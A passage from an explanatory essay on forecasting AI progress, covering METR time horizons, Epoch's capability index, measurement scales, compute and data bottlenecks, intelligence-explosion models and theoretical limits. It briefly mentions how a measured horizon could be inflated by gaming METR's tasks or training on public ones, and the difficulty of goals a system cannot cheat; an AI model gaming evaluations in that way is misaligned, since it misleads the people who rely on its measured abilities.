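The bottom row shows how much the targets matter. The product of two exponentials that Ge and colleagues fitted has more than eight times the error of METR's exponential. If they had fitted it to minimise the error in the table, it could hardly have done worse than METR's, because a product of two exponentials can imitate a single exponential almost perfectly if the reasoning term is tiny.

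Measuring errors in minutes or hours also gives most of the weight to the newest models. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, so a curve that misses it by 10 per cent is off by 24 seconds. A 10 per cent miss on a model with a two-hour horizon is 12 minutes, which counts 900 times as much after squaring. A curve can therefore be far off, in proportion, for every model before 2024 and still score well. The error in the table mostly shows how well each curve fits the last few models, whose horizons happened to rise in nearly a straight line. METR's logarithmic errors give a 10 per cent miss the same weight for every model, which is better for testing whether growth has been exponential since 2019 but makes a recent bend easier to overlook.

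### A chain of S-curves

In the fitted base × reasoning model, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning ability on 6 June 2026. The earlier date fits reports of disappointing pre-training from the same month. But nearly all the listed models released after that date were reasoning models, so Ge and colleagues had little direct evidence of how base ability developed afterwards.

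They also proved a theorem about a simplified version, in which total capability is the product of any fixed number of technologies, each following an S-curve, with evenly spaced inflection points. Total capability grows exponentially until the first inflection point. It keeps growing between the first and last inflection points, but at a falling rate. After the last one, it is always at least a quarter of its maximum.

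The plateau at the end follows from the model's assumptions, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. If every technology has a ceiling and the number of technologies is limited, their product has a ceiling too. The simplified version also cannot account for the faster growth around 2024, when METR's doubling times became shorter, because its growth rate can only fall. The version they fitted to the data avoids this problem by adding reasoning only when the first reasoning models appear.

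The base × reasoning model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then fell below it. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, the time horizon would have grown from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the January tasks to about 19 hours by late November. The measured figure was about a working week, roughly twice that, although METR had changed its tasks again. So the model was probably too pessimistic about 2026 as well.

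These misses don't refute its central idea, which is that growth that looks like one smooth exponential may be a chain of S-curves, with a new method taking over whenever an old one runs out. Reasoning took over from larger training runs this way. On this view, as Ge and colleagues put it, extending the exponential means forecasting that breakthroughs will keep coming. They came often enough in the past decade to make that plausible, but a curve drawn through old results can't show whether another is coming. An S-curve fitted to the current method can at best predict the level at which that method will run out, which may not be the ceiling of AI because a new method could end the plateau.

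### The formulas behind the two main scales

All these arguments are about forecasting METR's time horizon in hours. But whether progress looks exponential depends partly on the scale used, and the two main scales come from nearly identical formulas.

METR models the chance that an AI system succeeds at a task as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the system's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon at 80 per cent success is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h. METR calculated in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 per cent success and about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80 per cent.

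For the ECI, Epoch models the score of an AI system on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger systems from weaker ones. Epoch estimates all three from the table of scores, then rescales the capabilities to give the published index. On a benchmark with α equal to 1, a system that scores 88 per cent has a capability 2 units above the difficulty, and one that scores 27 per cent has a capability 1 unit below it, so the two systems are 3 units apart.

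Replacing C with the logarithm of h, and D with the logarithm of t, turns Epoch's formula into METR's. A capability that rises by the same amount every year in Epoch's formula therefore corresponds to a horizon that is multiplied by the same factor every year in METR's, so the same progress can appear as a straight line on one chart and an exponential curve on the other. The main difference between the two methods is that METR times people on its tasks or estimates their times to get difficulty, while Epoch has to infer difficulty from the scores.

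*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by Nguyen and Fithian, re-analyses METR's data by first estimating each system's ability and then converting it to human time. The unconverted abilities, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the converted figures did.

### Lewis's argument that no scale has equal intervals

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) concludes from this kind of evidence that nobody can say whether AI capability as such is growing exponentially or hitting a wall. Both claims need a scale with equal intervals, on which one unit is the same amount of improvement everywhere. Temperature has such a scale, since a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals a rise from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that the intervals on every available scale of AI capability depend on a choice its builders made.

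Suppose a job has many steps, a single mistake ruins it, and AI developers halve the error rate every four months.

| Month | Accuracy on each step | Steps completed with an even chance | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 69 | 0 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 138 | 1 |
| 8 | 99.75% | 277 | 2 |
| 12 | 99.875% | 554 | 3 |

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about the shape of progress if they chart different measures. Accuracy levels off just below 100 per cent, the number of steps grows exponentially, and the number of doublings rises in a straight line.

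Lewis applies the point to both scales. The ECI formula sets in advance how many units of capability separate a score of 27 per cent from one of 50 per cent, and assumes a curve of the same basic shape for every benchmark. Other shapes can fit the scores just as well. Without the assumption of a common shape, the data would determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

The time horizon has a natural unit, the hour, but Lewis doubts that hours measure capability evenly. Studies of test-takers suggest that completion time rises exponentially as a task gets harder for the person doing it. A doctoral student in mathematics may need an hour for a problem that would take an untrained adult weeks of study, yet few people would call the student hundreds of times better at mathematics. The hours also depend on who is being timed. METR's engineers were about ten times as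 fast as outside contractors at tasks taken from the engineers' work on METR's code.

On METR's tasks, the plain percentage of tasks solved rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the horizon, by about 6 percentage points per doubling. Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. If every added hour of horizon were an equal gain in capability, the 426-minute step between these consecutive versions would, oddly, be a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5.

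Lewis also explains how the acceleration of 2024 could have appeared without AI progress speeding up. METR's original suite had 66 one-step tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 longer software tasks and 7 complex research tasks, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Growth picked up at about the time when the best models could already do the one-step tasks and further gains had to come from the longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady improvement would look like a speed-up at that point. Something similar may have happened in the ECI. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have, on average, about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones, and many of them test the mathematics, coding and many-step problems that suit reasoning models. WeirdML, the one measure on which Epoch found no acceleration, is a single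 benchmark with lower discrimination.

Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may be more discriminating, in which case Epoch's formula already adjusts for this correctly. But the possibility that the explanation is right weakens the evidence for the 2024 speed-up, since the ECI and the time horizon may both show a speed-up only because they share a distortion.

The general argument is convincing against the claim that AI "in general" became twice as capable in a year, but it is weaker against narrower claims. If a manager wants to know how long a software job an AI agent can handle alone, the growth in job length, measured in hours, answers the question, whatever its relation to intelligence. The difficulty comes when people move from hours to capability itself and still call the growth "exponential".

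### What can be said without a scale

Stretching or squeezing an axis can't change which of two models is ahead. If several generations of models stopped beating the earlier ones on tasks that were still unsolved, every scale would therefore show a plateau. But progress can slow on one scale and hold steady on another, so rank order can show that improvement on a given set of tasks has stopped, but not that it is about to stop.

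Rank order can't show how fast AI is improving either. Lewis imagines that Anthropic has a much better model ready and all its competitors have given up. If Anthropic releases only that model, the chart of ranks goes up by one place. If it releases a hundred small upgrades first, the chart shows a burst of progress, though the final model is the same.

Comparing models on single tasks avoids the problem of scale, because the results don't depend on the choice of axis. Opus 4.5 failed at least sometimes on six of the tasks METR has made public, and Opus 4.6 did better on five of them. One of the five was a task in reinforcement learning with a small language model, at which Opus 4.5 had never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Both models failed every time on the sixth. These results don't generalise easily, however. METR reported in a January note that horizons for visual computer use were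 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, so a plateau in other work might not show up in a record of software tasks.

Money is measured on a scale with equal intervals, and Lewis considers it the least bad general measure. What customers will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, but not how much more capable the model is. Amounts of compute can also be compared exactly. If a new model matches an old one with a tenth of the compute, it is ten times as efficient at that level of performance, but the new method would not necessarily be ten times as capable with the old amount of compute.

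Test results are also only loosely linked to economic value. While horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR first found that AI made software engineers about 20 per cent less productive, then that it made them about 20 per cent more productive, though Lewis attaches many caveats to the second figure. The rise in horizons alone would have led someone to expect a much larger change. Someone looking only at productivity in 2025 might have concluded that AI coding tools had failed.

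### How saturation imitates a plateau and widens the error bars

Saturation makes all of this harder because it hides improvements in raw scores and magnifies small errors on fitted scales. On a 100-question test scored with Epoch's formula, with α equal to 1, a system that improves by one unit from a score of 50 gains 23 more correct answers, while a system that improves by one unit from 98 gains only about one. The second improvement looks like a plateau on a chart of raw scores. The fitted scale shows its full size, but at such high scores a single lucky answer or faulty question can make one system look a whole unit better than another.

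METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, over twice as many as before, but none was longer than 30 hours. When a model succeeds at many of the longest tasks, few results are left to show its time horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. METR calculates its confidence intervals by drawing many random samples from its own tasks and repeating the analysis on each. Some samples leave out most of the hard tasks that the model failed, and in those the estimated horizon can become enormous. As a result, the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

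Because there are so few long tasks, results on short ones affect the estimated horizon in unexpected ways. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which it had not done, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing the occasional failures on these tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so predicted success fell to 50 per cent at a shorter task length.

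Individual tasks also affect a model's measured horizon more than they should. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that then determined the leading models' horizons, so one or two more successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thought the high scores on them looked legitimate.

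Estimates of how long the longest tasks take people are also uncertain. METR calculated that 80 per cent of its staff's estimates were within a factor of four of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest estimates probably include those with the most exaggerated ones, which would make the best models' horizons too long. METR's rough correction reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 per cent, but METR stressed that the size of this effect was very uncertain. Most of the other reasonable changes METR tried also shortened the newest models' horizons, though these usually stayed within the published intervals.

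Saturation can therefore hide a real improvement in one year and exaggerate one in the next. The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, as METR did in November 2026, but Nguyen and Fithian point out that nobody knows how hard such tasks are for AI compared with those in the January suite. If difficulty rises more steeply beyond 30 hours, the time horizon will grow more slowly even if the models improve as fast as before. If it rises more gently, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, the horizon could grow rapidly with little improvement in the models.

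## Which shortages could stop progress, and could AI research make up for them?

Past results would hardly reveal a ceiling on AI progress until AI was well on its way to reaching it, so forecasters also study what progress depends on: chips, electricity, money, training data and time for experiments. A shortage of any of these could slow AI down long before it reached a theoretical limit.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers on how AI might develop beyond human level, divides the past decade's growth in "effective compute" into three factors. The amount of calculation per dollar of chips has grown about 1.5-fold a year, and spending on chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Multiplied together and rounded down, these factors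 give about tenfold annual growth.

If spending stopped growing but chips and algorithms kept improving at their current rates, effective compute would still grow about 4.5-fold a year. If chips stopped improving as well, it would grow threefold a year. A single shortage would therefore probably slow progress rather than stop it, as long as algorithms can keep improving without the extra compute. Whether they can is the most disputed question about bottlenecks.

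### Chips and electricity

The supply of chips responds slowly to demand. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Ord (2026) writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it takes decades to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on today's chips.

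AI companies can offset a chip shortage for a while by taking a larger share of the supply. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that about a third of the compute coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two companies could therefore at most triple their intake by taking all of the supply. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so at that pace a tripling would cover less than a year of growth.

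Electricity is a similar problem, because the largest AI sites need about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Genewein and colleagues cite heavy investment in power and in sites of this size as a reason to think growth could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade. By then, effective compute would be about 1,000 times what it is now. But they consider it equally possible that current methods will reach their limits by that time.

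### Money

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, as Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Together, the four companies plan to spend up to $740 billion, not all of it on AI, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

That is growth of about 80 per cent in a year, slower than the 2.5-fold growth in the estimate of effective compute. If the four companies' spending grew 2.5-fold every year from now on, it would reach about $29 trillion in 2030, close to the current annual output of the US economy. Growth at that rate therefore has to end within a few years, even if AI turns out to be very profitable.

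It could end sooner if lenders lose confidence. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one area more likely to spread. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. The Bank also said that share prices looked "stretched" on some measures and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expect.

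A financial crash would slow the growth of compute, but existing data centres would remain, and existing AI capabilities would probably keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms alone cut the compute cost of a given task at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. AI could therefore spread widely even if its capabilities stopped improving for a time.

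### Training data

Data is the shortage with the clearest predicted date. Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Human experts can write demonstrations for models to copy, but they may struggle to do so for tasks beyond their own abilities.

Developers can already partly make up for a shortage of data in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning lets models learn from their own checked attempts. AI research has some of the same advantages, since an agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the result improved. In biology, the check may be a laboratory experiment that takes weeks and produces an ambiguous result. Progress could therefore plateau in some fields for lack of data while continuing in others.

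The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel commissioned a study that compared training text and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, had written that such a finding could make rapid self-improvement less likely. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that the data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and at generating synthetic text. Both are ordinary machine-learning work, which AI could take over. This is a good reply for pre-training text, but filtering can't supply facts that nobody has written down.

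### Experiments and training runs

Adding researchers can't speed up some research. A large training run can take three months or more, and researchers often need its results to decide what to try next. Companies could instead improve one model repeatedly after pre-training, or use more efficient methods to reach the same level with a shorter run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

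Developers have also used more compute by making training runs longer, but Emberson and Edelman forecast in 2025 that the largest runs would probably stop getting longer by around 2027.

### What a scaling law says about diminishing returns

More compute brings smaller and smaller improvements in a language model's predictions. Researchers describe the pattern with a scaling law, for example

L = E + A / C^a

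L is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, and C is the compute used in training. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no reader could always guess an author's next word. A and a are constants estimated from past models. The second term, A / C^a, is the reducible error, which more compute can remove.

Halving the reducible error means doubling C^a, which takes 2^(1/a) times as much compute. If a is 0.05, that is 2^20, or about a million times as much. The next halving takes another factor of a million.

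The exponent of 0.05 is an older estimate, and the answer depends heavily on it. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by fitting a curve with no term for irreducible error, E. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included E in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and their results imply an exponent of about 0.15. At that exponent, halving the reducible error takes about 100 times as much compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that halving takes two years, compared with six years at an exponent of 0.05.

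Neither estimate shows how much more a model will be able to do. L is an average over all kinds of text, and most words are easy to predict. In a worked physics problem, a weak model can guess nearly all the connecting words, but predicting the final number may require understanding the problem. Learning to get that number right hardly changes the average. Small gains in reliability can also let a system complete much longer tasks with many steps. Reinforcement learning improves a model's success at tasks without necessarily improving its predictions of ordinary text.

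Steeply diminishing returns are therefore compatible with time horizons that double several times a year. Genewein and colleagues think that exponential growth in effective compute could lead to linear or exponential growth in capability, or anything in between. They also note that simple scaling laws predict well over a limited range and sometimes break down.

### How self-improvement could offset a shortage

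Recursive self-improvement might make up for scarce inputs by supplying more research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to run AI equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. They base this on OpenAI being able to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and on AI agents producing about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's systems.

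These researchers would improve the software, making the next generation of AI researchers more numerous or more able, but the remaining improvements would become harder to find. Economists describe the balance between these effects with r, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest model, computing power is fixed, AI does all the research, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research per month.

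When r is 1.25, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/1.25), or 1.74, times as much research as the one before. But AI now works twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.87 times as long. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much research and 1.19 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling of software quality | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
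|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 14.3 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Fifth | 24 months | 12 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth | 57 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| All ten together | 24.6 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

If r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating, which people call an intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows, but AI researchers still make a large difference. When r is 0.8, for example, the second doubling takes about 14.3 months with them, and would take about 28.5 months if research effort never grew.

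### Published estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three branches of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort and compared it with gains in software efficiency. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, and the estimate for language models was the highest. The 90 per cent interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, included values well below 1.

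Chan and colleagues average these estimates and calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace about 17 months after AI starts doing all the research. They assume that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

The forecast also relies on an unusually high value for λ, which measures how much research speeds up when more people work at once. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Chan and colleagues use an average of 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months, which is still dramatic but six months longer than with their value.

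Counting papers on language models is a poor way to measure research effort because it leaves out papers on computer vision, a field from which language models have borrowed important ideas. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's staff and compute spending from 2022 to 2025. Their figures imply an r of about 0.96 if algorithms become three times as efficient each year. But Chan and colleagues assume that efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, or more than sixfold a year, and at that rate the same method gives an r of about 1.6. Uncertainty about the speed of past progress is therefore enough to move r across the threshold.

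Both methods could produce estimates that are too low. OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so the company's own growth overstates the growth of the total effort behind its models. Most estimates also omit improvements made after pre-training. However, the most serious known error would make the estimates too high. Research effort and compute grew together in the past, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on larger computers.

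Some algorithms are much more useful in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a model works on each piece of text. The design might save a tenth of the compute in a small run but three quarters in a run 100,000 times as large. With compute fixed, AI researchers would never get the larger saving. Davidson accepts that this counts against a software intelligence explosion but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and compute grows only modestly in that time. This is a guess, and Davidson asks companies to publish the data.

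### Can more researchers replace more compute?

All these estimates of r assume that extra research effort is useful even when compute is fixed. Suppose a company with 2,000 human researchers adds 20 million AI researchers but no computers. Each researcher's share of the compute for experiments falls by a factor of about 10,000. If good ideas need large experiments to confirm them, most of the new researchers will be waiting for compute.

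Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the possibility of an explosion depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can replace compute. If it is above 1, an explosion is possible when the returns to research are high enough. If it is below 1, compute limits how much even an unlimited number of researchers can achieve, and an explosion would need ideas to become easier to find so quickly that a constant number of human researchers could have caused one. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on whether the elasticity is above or below 1 as mixed.

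Ho and Whitfill also try the case between the two, an elasticity of exactly 1. Researchers alone can still bring unlimited progress, but part of the benefit is lost. Ho and Whitfill cut r by two thirds, based on the share of research budgets that companies spend on compute. This puts all of their estimates below 1, with the high estimate falling from 1.9 to about 0.6.

A compute bottleneck may still leave room for a large speed-up. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) uses a standard economic formula, with an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of about 0.83, to calculate that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. If labour and compute have equal weight in the formula, the maximum speed-up is 2^5, or 32. At 30 times the present speed, a decade's progress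 would take four months, though the pace would fall again as ideas became harder to find.

Tasks that only people can do are a separate bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better AI increases research. It becomes cheaper to run, so a company can run more of it, and it becomes able to do tasks that previously needed a person. Each has its own returns, and in the paper's model an intelligence explosion happens only if the smaller of the two returns is above 1. A billion copies of a system that can write code but can't choose a worthwhile experiment would still depend on people to choose the experiments.

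### Why accelerating growth has to end

With r at 1.25, the doublings in the table shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into 7.7 years. The model therefore implies infinite software quality in 2034, which nobody expects. Ord explains that such a model can still describe part of the process well, as an exponential can describe the early part of an S-curve, but that some new obstacle must limit progress before the infinite point.

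Ord thinks a likely obstacle is the generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to an improved successor. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, imagined AI systems taking over the work of improving computers. If the first doubling of computing speed took two years, the AI systems would then run twice as fast and finish the second in one year, the third in six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. But if each new generation of chips took at least three months, the doublings would stop getting shorter once they reached three months. Computers would still become 16 times as fast each year, which is extraordinary, but their speed would grow exponentially and never become infinite.

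Ord proves that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Larger improvements in each generation can't make up for a minimum generation time. Ord therefore expects that growth in any explosion would accelerate while AI was replacing slow human work, then continue at a fast but constant exponential rate, and finally level off.

Progress could level off for many reasons besides the limits of physics and logic. Silicon chips or neural networks may have limits that a different technology would not share, and there may be no training data for some skills. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels. Ord also warns against relying on a measured r. Whether growth runs away depends on returns over the whole course of the process, so measurements from a few years cannot confirm or rule out an explosion.

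AI progress can cause most of the trouble people fear from an intelligence explosion even if it never accelerates without limit. If AI research followed the same course ten times as fast, each year would bring progress that would otherwise have taken a decade. Laws, safety research and public understanding would have a tenth of the time to adapt.

### Where Erdil and Patel disagree

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil explained these views to Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent.

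Erdil says the main disagreement is about a "software-only singularity", in which AI makes enormous progress with fixed compute and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to justify giving this more than a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening in the next three years.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects much faster change, with AI matching the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. Patel's view changed mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, models could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and in September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

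Patel argues that AI research suits these abilities even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, and Ord has found very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. AI companies mainly want methods that work, and researchers can easily check whether a method has reduced prediction error on unseen text. Much progress has also come from combining known ideas. Patel cites a friend's argument that researchers could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier than they did.

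A critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't cheat. Patel answered that there are many good measures, such as how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, and that methods invented for one purpose often work more generally. The transformer, for example, began as a way to improve translation. This answer is convincing for inventing learning methods, but less so for judging work in a hospital or a court, where people disagree over what a good result is.

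The mathematical results are strong evidence that AI will be able to do much of AI research. They are weaker evidence against Erdil's view, because a mathematician can check a proof without building anything, while a new training method may need a large and expensive run before anyone knows that it works. METR found no obvious bottlenecks at Anthropic, but this doesn't settle the matter either, since the company was still adding compute. Erdil and Patel disagree about whether AI researchers can keep finding large improvements when compute and real-world data stop growing. Patel's forecast depends on their largely being able to, unless compute also grows very quickly.

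Researchers who take the possibility seriously don't all expect an extreme result. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guessed that AI able to automate all AI research would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and only about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. The 20 per cent figure isn't directly comparable with Erdil's similar one, which also includes the chance that full automation doesn't arrive within three years.

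Ho and Whitfill suggest testing the assumption directly. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compare how many useful algorithms they find. It could also check whether the methods that work best in small training runs also work best in large ones. If they do, researchers can use small runs to choose methods for large ones, and a shortage of compute matters less. Only a few companies can afford the largest runs, and they already hold much of the relevant data. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss the case for making that data public.

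## Is there an upper limit in principle, and how far above human ability does it lie?

More money can ease a shortage of chips or electricity, but some limits would remain however much anyone spent. Such a limit may or may not lie near human ability. A careful ten-year-old can play noughts and crosses as well as anything ever could. Multiplying two five-digit numbers also has a limit, since no answer is better than the correct one, but very few people can do it in their heads, while a pocket calculator does it instantly.

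### The energy cost of computation

Physics sets a minimum amount of energy needed to erase information. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing one bit (a single 0 or 1) releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which is enough power to erase 7 × 10²¹ bits per second at Landauer's minimum.

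Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that a computer doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second could probably match the brain if it had the right software. Even if each calculation erased a thousand bits, Landauer's limit would allow about 7,000 times that rate on the 20 watts the brain uses. A data centre that uses a gigawatt draws as much power as 50 million brains.

Today's technology will fall well short of Landauer's limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated that chips using the current kind of transistor could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as they were then. Physics therefore leaves enormous room for machines to do more computation than people do. How much the extra computation would improve results depends on the task.

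### Games with perfect play

The best human draughts players have almost reached the game's upper limit. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player, lost only a few games in over 40 years, so a perfect player could hardly have improved on his results.

Chess has a limit as well, because every position is a win for one side or a draw with best play, though nobody has worked out which is true of the starting position. The limit is far above human ability. Rating lists put the best programs more than 700 points above the highest human rating ever achieved. Under the usual formula, a player rated d points lower than an opponent scores an average of 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game, which for a gap of 700 is less than 2 points in 100 games. The comparison is rough,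 since the programs earn their ratings mostly against each other.

The programs may be close to the limit. They draw so many games from the normal starting position that tournament organisers make them start from unbalanced ones.

### Chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a large error in predicting the future. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every day and a half, measurements ten times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about five days, because the error needs 3.3 doublings to grow tenfold. Another tenfold improvement would add less time, since errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster than errors in large storms.

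Fuqing Zhang and colleagues concluded in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019) that day-to-day forecasts can't reach much beyond two weeks. At the time, the best forecasts were useful for about ten days. An experienced forecaster without a computer can predict something about tomorrow and perhaps the day after, so the limit is well beyond unaided human ability but only a few days beyond the best computer forecasts.

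The two-week figure may be too low. Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions fed to GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, and got useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead. But they chose those adjustments by looking at the weather that followed, which no real forecaster can do.

### Problems that no algorithm can solve

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite, so the prediction would be wrong.

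This limit applies equally to AI and to people using any fixed method. It rules out a method that works for every case, but someone might still settle any number of individual cases. In 2024 an online collaboration finished classifying all Turing machines with five internal states, which are very simple programs. Decades earlier, researchers had found the one that turned out to run longest before stopping (47,176,870 steps). Mathematicians have also built a machine with fewer than 750 states whose behaviour can't be settled using the standard axioms of mathematics. An AI could get much further than people have with machines between those two sizes.

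### Hard problems after October 2026

Other problems have an algorithm that always works but may take far too long. In 3-SAT, the standard example, the task is to set n variables to true or false so that every condition on a list is met, where each condition involves three variables. For example, a host choosing guests might require that Anna comes, or Ben stays away, or Carla comes. Checking every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, so a computer a million times as fast can handle only 20 more variables in the same time. Someone who expects a low ceiling can argue that much useful planning and design work is like this, so even a vastly more powerful AI would gain little.

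The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) made this kind of argument more precise. It stated that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a separate refutation found by an internal Claude model.

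Arguments that relied on the ETH have lost that support. One showed that, if the ETH is true, no algorithm can find a group of k mutual friends in a large network much faster than by checking every group of that size. But the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the conclusions may still be true for other reasons. The new algorithm also doesn't help solve some other hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

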